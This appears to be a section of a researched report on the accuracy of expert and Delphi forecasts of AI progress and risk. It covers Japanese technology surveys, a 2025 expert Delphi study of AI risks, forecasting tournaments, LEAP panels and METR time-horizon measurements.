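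Even this item requires some judgment to score, because it doesn't specify a test or whether a machine may have seen the questions before. Prior exposure matters for language models, which learn from text on the internet. The item on office work is much vaguer. American unemployment was about 6% in 1979, but that figure alone can't show how many workers automation had displaced, because people whose jobs disappear may find others.

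### AI in Japan's surveys

Japan's national surveys, which have an overall realization rate of about 70%, show what specialists thought worth asking about AI over a much longer period. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched a database of about 10,000 survey topics for "AI" and the Japanese term for artificial intelligence and found 122 topics, the earliest from 1987.

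The 1987 survey had 13 AI topics and the 1992 survey had 14. The number fell to one in 2005 and none in 2010, then rose to 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth survey, which experts answered in 2024. AI's share of all topics was 1.2% in 1992 and 5.3% in the twelfth survey.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to booms in AI that began around 1980 and 2010, allowing a few years for the organizers to choose the topics and run the rounds. The organizers seem to have reacted to the field's rises and declines more than they anticipated them. The 2010 survey had no topic that mentioned AI, although the current boom was about to begin. However, the search finds only topics that use one of the two terms, so it would miss a question about speech recognition or robots whose writer had avoided an unfashionable name.

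Respondents also scored each topic's importance, and Kishimoto and Tomizawa highlight topics that scored 80 or more. The table lists some of the early topics.

| Topic | Survey | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Robots for work in space | 1987 | 90 |
| Safe takeoff and landing of aircraft | 1987 | 89 |
| Workstation that does a secretary's work | 1987 | 61 |
| Home AI that checks the health of elderly or disabled people | 1987 | 57 |
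| Teaching AI with a veteran teacher's knowledge | 1987 | 51 |
| Conversational AI that suggests hints for new ideas | 1992 | 49 |
| Home AI that advises parents and children | 1987 | 30 |

Respondents foresaw much of what people now do with chatbots but thought it unimportant. The family adviser has the lowest score of all 122 topics. Respondents cared most about machines for space and aviation, where a failure could kill people or wreck an expensive mission. A planner who used the scores to divide a research budget would have put tutors and assistants near the bottom.

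Scores also fell when the same topic came up again during the decline. An AI chip that understands emotions scored 64 in 1997, 59 in 2001 and 49 in 2005, and the secretary's workstation dropped from 61 in 1987 to 53 in 1992. Respondents may have learned how hard these problems were, or shared the general disappointment with AI.

The early topics mostly did not include general-purpose AI. They described separate systems for teaching, office work and advice, whereas a single language model can attempt all of these. The topics also tended to describe AI as a machine located where it would be used. As late as 2015, one of the highest-scoring topics was a portable AI the size of a lunch box. People now use their phones to connect to AI systems in distant data centers.

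Kishimoto and Tomizawa compare the topics and their importance but not the forecast dates, so their study can't show whether the dates for AI kept moving later, as the dates for preventing the spread of cancer did.

The twelfth survey had 4,761 respondents. Its AI topics include general-purpose AI that outperforms specialists, AI that proposes protocols for scientific experiments, and personal AI that acts as a family doctor, tutor, trainer or secretary. Language models already draft experimental protocols and tutor students, so an auditor could class such topics as partially realized. The survey also covers measures to prepare for AI that surpasses humans, which involve policy as much as technology.

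### Ranking what to work on

In 2021 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi to draw up a research agenda for forecasting AI progress. They asked experts which questions and methods researchers should put first, so the panel gave priorities rather than dates. The experts gave high priority to how to validate forecasts when some of the events are still in the future, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good the available measures of AI performance are. They considered statistical methods more promising but thought other techniques could supplement them.

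Nobody can calculate an error for such a list. One could check whether researchers followed it and whether the resulting work proved useful, but a question they neglected might have been just as valuable. As in a policy Delphi, close agreement matters less than good ideas and the reasons for them.

Delphi studies of AI are no longer rare, and a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues covered 13 of them. The 2025 study of 272 experts is unusual for its large panel and for covering probabilities as well as priorities.

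### Recruiting 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals. Alexander Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland invited 826 people, whom they found through a database of researchers and practitioners and through nominations from participants, and 163 (20%) took part. The researchers also recruited through a public form and professional networks, where they could not track the response rate.

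Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were in North America or Europe. Only nine worked for companies developing the most advanced AI. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

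Panelists answered only about risks they said they knew, except for one question about their main concerns. The number of experts therefore ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions people cannot explain. This rule excludes many uninformed guesses, but specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and feedback would do little to correct a bias they share.

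Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. That is a much higher share than in Japan's tenth survey. The AI study was smaller and quicker, and many of its panelists were named as coauthors, which may have given them a reason to stay.

### Scales, scenarios and feedback

For each risk, panelists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. RAND's science panel had similarly divided its points among periods of time.

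These thresholds are far from equivalent. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more, which would make a million deaths equivalent to at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two panelists who both answered 20% could have had very different events in mind, such as an expensive cyberattack and an engineered pandemic. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After testing the survey on six experts, the researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but they left the level below ending at $10 billion.

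Panelists gave one set of answers for "business as usual", in which governments and organizations take no additional measures against AI risks, and another for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid anchoring panelists on a particular budget or policy, and they accept that panelists may therefore have imagined different policies.

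The feedback between rounds included a language model's summary of the panelists' comments. On AI that pursues its own goals, for instance, the summary described a split between panelists who thought a disaster was unlikely but could happen very fast and panelists who thought current systems could not have such goals. The survey also filled in each panelist's previous answers. This saved time but made keeping an answer easier than reconsidering it, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence of a settled opinion.

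The paper reports the final estimates but doesn't compare them with earlier rounds, so it doesn't show whether the feedback moved the panel's averages or only brought the answers closer together. The researchers have published their data, which may let others make the comparison.

### The panel's estimates

The table gives the average probability of catastrophe by late 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity. The 95% intervals are for business as usual.

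| Risk | Experts in this area | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

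Under business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was at least 5% for every risk and stayed above 10% for five: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Estimates fell most for risks that started high. Panelists may think those risks are easier to reduce, but high estimates also have more room to fall, and the researchers say their design can't separate the two explanations.

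These averages are means, so a minority can have a large effect on them. If 80 of 100 experts gave a 5% chance and the other 20 gave 85%, the median would be 5% but the mean would be 21%, a figure nobody gave. The researchers report that panelists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% intervals indicate how much the mean might vary between similar panels, but would not reveal a bias that all such panels share.

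The estimates also can't simply be combined, because the risks overlap. An attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design, for example, could count as both a weapons risk and a dangerous capability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But if all the catastrophes were the same event, the combined chance could be as low as the highest single estimate, 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one.

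They also say that the numbers summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, since the panelists are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a known record. A heading on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary for general readers, omits this caveat and states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, though the sentence below it attributes the judgment to experts. Both the paper and the summary add that many risk-management frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable. The frameworks the paper cites come from dam safety, where engineers can draw on records of past failures. The panel's estimates are a reason to investigate these risks, but comparing the estimates with a dam's probability of failure makes them seem more precise than they are.

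### Who is vulnerable, and who should act?

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. It judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among economic sectors, the panel rated information, finance and national security the most exposed.

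Panelists seemed to agree most at the ends of the scale. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the researchers' definition of consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may be arithmetic. The definition requires a minimum share of answers to fall exactly on the median, given as 60% in the main text and 50% in the supplement. When the median is 5, the top score, at least half the answers must be 5, but a median of 3 doesn't require half to be 3 because answers can fall on both sides of it.

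The ranking of risks depended on the question too. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, about twice the 12.5% each risk would get if everyone chose three at random. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but only 20th by estimated severity. People may worry about a harm because it seems certain or likely to affect them personally, even if they don't expect it to kill a million people.

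The researchers point out that evidence could in principle settle some of the disagreements about who is vulnerable. Disagreements about responsibility, however, are largely about values, so if regulators later act on a risk, that does not prove the panel was right to hold them responsible for it.

### Checking the harm estimates in 2030

Some of the probabilities can be scored after September 2030, when the five years end. Those for deaths and financial losses are the best suited to scoring because they have numerical thresholds. Someone would still have to decide how much of a loss to attribute to AI, for example when criminals use a chatbot to write part of the code for an attack they might have carried out anyway.

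The scenarios are a bigger obstacle to checking the forecasts. Those for business as usual apply only if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and those with mitigations only if they make the efforts the panelists had in mind. If new safeguards fall somewhere in between, defenders of either set of forecasts could say that its conditions never held.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence of the panel's skill. If dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe, the estimate of 21.5% gets a good Brier score of 0.046, but a forecast of 1% would get 0.0001. If they do cause one, the scores would be 0.616 and 0.980. The other risks would add less evidence than the same number of independent risks, because one event could settle several of them at once.

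The panelists also gave probabilities for "substantial" harm, such as 1 to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million, and for "severe" harm, up to a million deaths or $10 billion. These forecasts would make a better test than the forecasts of catastrophe because events of these sizes are more common, so an auditor could compare the panel's whole distribution with what happened for each risk. In the meantime, forecasting platforms offer a rougher check. The researchers found their estimates consistent with those platforms' to within an order of magnitude, which means that estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

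## How accurate have experts been about AI progress?

Since 2022, experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least on benchmarks and in mathematics. They have overestimated some of its effects on business and society and underestimated others. The 272-expert study used full Delphi rounds, but its forecasts can't be scored until 2030. Most forecasts that can already be scored come from surveys and tournaments without full Delphi feedback, so they measure the accuracy of the judgments a Delphi panel would start from.

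### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month exercise on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) scores forecasts on the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then.

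Four of these outcomes concerned AI's abilities. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
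| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the outcome that occurred, for a Brier score of 0.95, and experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Better language models drove all four outcomes, so the outcomes are not four separate tests. Based on the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 if they were independent, and one in 43 (2.3%) if they were as closely linked as possible. Even one in 43 would be a bad miss, but it could have come from a single mistake about how fast language models would improve.

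The participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines did. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on these two climate questions.

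Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that the simple rules did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The comparison therefore doesn't show that extending the trend would have beaten the participants on AI.

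An earlier set of forecasts had a similar pattern. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI from Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications. Perhaps they misjudged how much progress a given amount of computing and research would produce. About 70% of the final forecasts were better than a maximally uncertain guess, but their average score was far below Metaculus's usual level for questions about quantities.

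### Who sits on LEAP

Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute asks many of the same people new questions every month. Tetlock and Karger report that the panel began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. The organizers listed about 4,000 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, choosing people whom a policymaker might consult. The computer scientists included highly cited researchers, and the company staff included contributors to leading models. By November 2025, 280 of these experts had completed at least one survey. About 60 superforecasters and more than 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions.

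Participation was lowest among company staff, at 57 people from a list of 1,640. The organizers weighted the answers so that the respondents' known characteristics matched those of the original lists, and this did not change their main results. Weighting can't correct for traits the lists don't record, such as an unusual interest in forecasting.

Each survey, or wave, has a theme, such as science or AI research. For most quantities, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and they explain their forecasts in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays panelists partly for accuracy. It also tells them in advance exactly how it will determine the correct answer to each question, which RAND's 1964 panelists never knew.

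LEAP resembles the first round of a Delphi study because it collects numerical forecasts and reasons from a varied panel. Panelists can compare their answers with the group's once the institute publishes the results, but there is no second round in which they can revise their answers before the forecast becomes final.

### Coding problems and task length

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of problems the best AI model would solve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed.

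This miss looks larger than it was because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader commenting on the results pointed out. At the time of the survey, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. Scores on later sets of problems may be lower, but the institute will count the highest score, so the final answer can't fall below 33%.

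The experts' forecasts of task length soon looked too low as well. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, when LEAP's eighth wave opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, compared with 3.5 hours for the median superforecaster and 3 hours for the median member of the public.

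On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast was already below that result, and the experts' forecast was only 18 minutes above it, with more than seven months left in the forecast period. In the same survey, the median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

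### The Millennium Prize

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the equations can sometimes "blow up". OpenAI said in a statement, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that its AI agents found the solution in about 88 hours and that a model took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

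The table compares the median expert's forecasts from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) with those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute and explained his reasoning in an interview. The September result counts as a success in the Brier scores.

| Deadline | Median expert | Brier score | Mayland | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 2% | 0.96 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
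| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |

The same event makes the median expert's forecast look reasonable for 2040 and poor for 2027. It happened so early that the median expert had given it at most a one-in-ten chance of happening by then. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised this way one time in ten, so this result alone would not prove a bias. But progress on the benchmarks was also faster than expected, which makes the result more worrying.

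The Forecasting Research Institute's official scores will be different, because its rules count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognizes the solution. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication. Recognition can't come before late 2028, so the forecasts for 2027 will be scored as if the event had not happened. The median expert's 10% will look slightly too high, and Mayland, who had read the rules and cut his forecast almost to zero, will get a nearly perfect score.

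The forecasts for 2030 are even harder to interpret. The Clay Institute took more than seven years to recognize the only earlier solution to one of its prize problems, so a panelist could have expected AI to solve a problem by 2027 and still given a low probability for 2030. Mayland suspected the rules were lowering other people's forecasts. It would have been better to ask separately when AI would find a proof and when the institute would accept it.

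Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a stricter question, which required an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. A forecast from so few people is weak evidence, but their forecast for 2030 was close to that of LEAP's experts.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

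People who already expected rapid AI progress were better at forecasting benchmark results for 2025. Around the start of that year, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly its own readers and followers, and the research group Epoch AI analyzed the results. About three-quarters of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

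| Measure, end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
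| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but the later figure doubles the error. About two-thirds of the forecasters on the final leaderboard had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

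Forecasters' explanations of their Cybench predictions suggest an avoidable mistake. Some focused on how hard the test was and did not extend the past trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests might attract unwelcome attention.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks its models posed. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Many forecasters doubted that a model could give much help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

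Outside the benchmarks, forecasters' two largest errors were underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. A general belief that AI will progress quickly therefore did not lead to accurate forecasts of its effects, for which good data to extrapolate from is also scarcer.

Accurate benchmark forecasts are only weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which launched the next survey, suggests that they naively put the world on track for human-level AI in 2030, the forecasters' median date. But people who expected it after 2030 forecast the year's events about as well as those who expected it sooner. Similarly, participants' accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so neither exercise shows whose distant forecasts to trust. The new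 survey closed in January 2026 and asks about developments during that year, so its full results won't be available until the year is over.

Partial evidence for 2026 again suggests that forecasts underestimated AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored ten predictions made that January about what AI could do by December. By mid-August, progress in mathematics was well ahead of expectations, and several AI systems had got perfect scores at that year's mathematics olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on track, and no AI was close to planning a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. However, the forecaster relied on AI models for much of the scoring and chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

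Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but experts also outperformed superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Company leaders have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, and they could easily be the least accurate group if progress slows.

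### How the question changes the date

Forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, but repeated surveys show how unstable these forecasts are. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results, including 2,778 responses from the last survey.

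Researchers asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The table gives the year by which the group's average probability reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
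| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents predicted that automating all occupations would take 69 years longer than automating all tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and others, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

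Reversing a question also changed the answer. Some respondents received a year and gave a probability, while others received a probability and gave a year. In 2023, people who received years put the date by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task 34 years away, while people who received probabilities put it 17 years away.

The date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Across the 32 individual tasks that appeared in both later surveys, the average date moved just one year earlier. Respondents expected most of those tasks in less than ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, respondents do not seem to have based their forecast for all tasks on their forecasts for individual ones.

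AI researchers have not always become more optimistic either. When surveyors asked again about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, the predicted dates were later for 15 of them. The tendency to underestimate AI is clearest in forecasts since 2022 and may not be permanent.

LEAP's headline date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists. In 2026, the median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happened, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which straight-line interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts at around 2057. This date is only approximate, since the calculation combines separate medians.

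### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of panelists would then choose each as the best match for reality. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load some dishwashers. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option, and the choice of scenarios might have pulled everyone's answers toward faster progress.

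Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied that the slow scenario also covered any progress slower than it described, because panelists were choosing the best match. Other questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer. Murphy also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This partly supports the criticism, because if some readers think a scenario describes the present and others think it describes something close to human-level AI, they are answering different questions.

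The Navier–Stokes result weakens Bouchard's worry that the slow scenario was too ambitious. In that scenario, AI systems rarely produced new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, but the result came less than a year after the criticism. It doesn't answer the objection about anchoring. Answering that would require asking a separate group about different scenarios.

The institute did accept another objection. It had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but panelists had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance and expects the whole panel to agree in 2030 about whether it happened. The share choosing "rapid" would then be either 100% or 0%. The most likely share is 0% and the average is 40%, so the panelist's answer reveals the probability only if they report the average. The forum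 user titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably also misread the question, since it was long and complex.

Murphy defended asking about panelists' future votes because this gives the institute an outcome to score and lets it reward accuracy. By December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to describe a predicted share of the panel.

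### Would feedback rounds have helped?

Whether feedback would have helped depends on some panelists having better reasons that the rest would have recognized. The Millennium Prize question is the best case for feedback. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which press reports later identified as Navier–Stokes. According to LEAP, panelists with low forecasts mostly either did not mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland, who gave it more weight than anything else, pointed out that someone who had never seen it would approach the question very differently. In a second round, every panelist could have seen the statement.

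The high forecasters also tended to think that improved language models, combined with tools such as proof checkers, would be enough, while many low forecasters thought AI would need an entirely new design. OpenAI's account, which describes millions of messages between agents and billions of words' worth of output, fits the high forecasters' view much better.

But a panelist reading both sides in 2025 might reasonably have preferred the low forecasters' reasons. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years, and in June the president of the Clay Institute had said of them, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious." A Millennium problem can take a mathematician's whole career, far longer than the afternoon that Olympiad problems take. The Clay Institute's two-year rule was also a sound reason to lower the official forecasts. If panelists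 had received only the median, 20%, as feedback, the high forecasters might have lowered their forecasts.

The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey contained two errors, and feedback could have corrected one but probably not the other. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. One well-informed panelist could have told the others. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had extrapolated from growth rates of two or three times a year, so sharing those explanations could have made the low forecast look better supported.

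The 2022 tournament is the strongest evidence against expecting much from feedback. It had four stages and rewarded participants for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Yet *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and very little convergence. Experts and superforecasters had months to persuade each other, but the superforecasters still gave the AI outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did. They may have spent more effort debating catastrophes than benchmark scores, but the chance to exchange reasons was not enough to make them agree.

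LEAP's experts and superforecasters moved closer together on a question that the institute repeated after nine months. Panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the most important technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. The panelists could have read the earlier results by then, but they had also seen nine months of AI progress. To separate the two effects, the institute would have to show the reasons panelists gave the first time to only some of the panel.

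## How could the two methods be combined to forecast AI progress?

A panel could start from a published trend in AI capabilities, adjust it anonymously, exchange reasons and then adjust it again. The trend would give the Delphi study a baseline, so anyone could later check whether the experts had improved on it. Panelists could criticize each adjustment before it became final. Forecasters have already tried parts of this procedure separately, with mixed results. The baseline is a weak point, because the best-known data series began only recently and models keep becoming too capable for its tasks to measure.

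### METR's time horizon

That series is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

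chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, a formula that appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

If *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when *β* is 1 and about 2.1 hours when *β* is 0.8.

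A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers had little background on each task, so two hours is closer to the time a new hire would need than to the time needed by someone who knows the project.

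The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
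| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November it published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

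The doubling time depends on where the trend starts and which tasks are used. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. With METR's earlier task set, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so progress over the same period looked faster.

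### Growth is easier to measure than level

METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

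*WeirdML Time Horizons*, based on a separate set of machine-learning tasks, shows the same pattern. It gives a doubling time of 4.8 months (about 146 days), close to METR's figure for the period since 2023, but it estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate.

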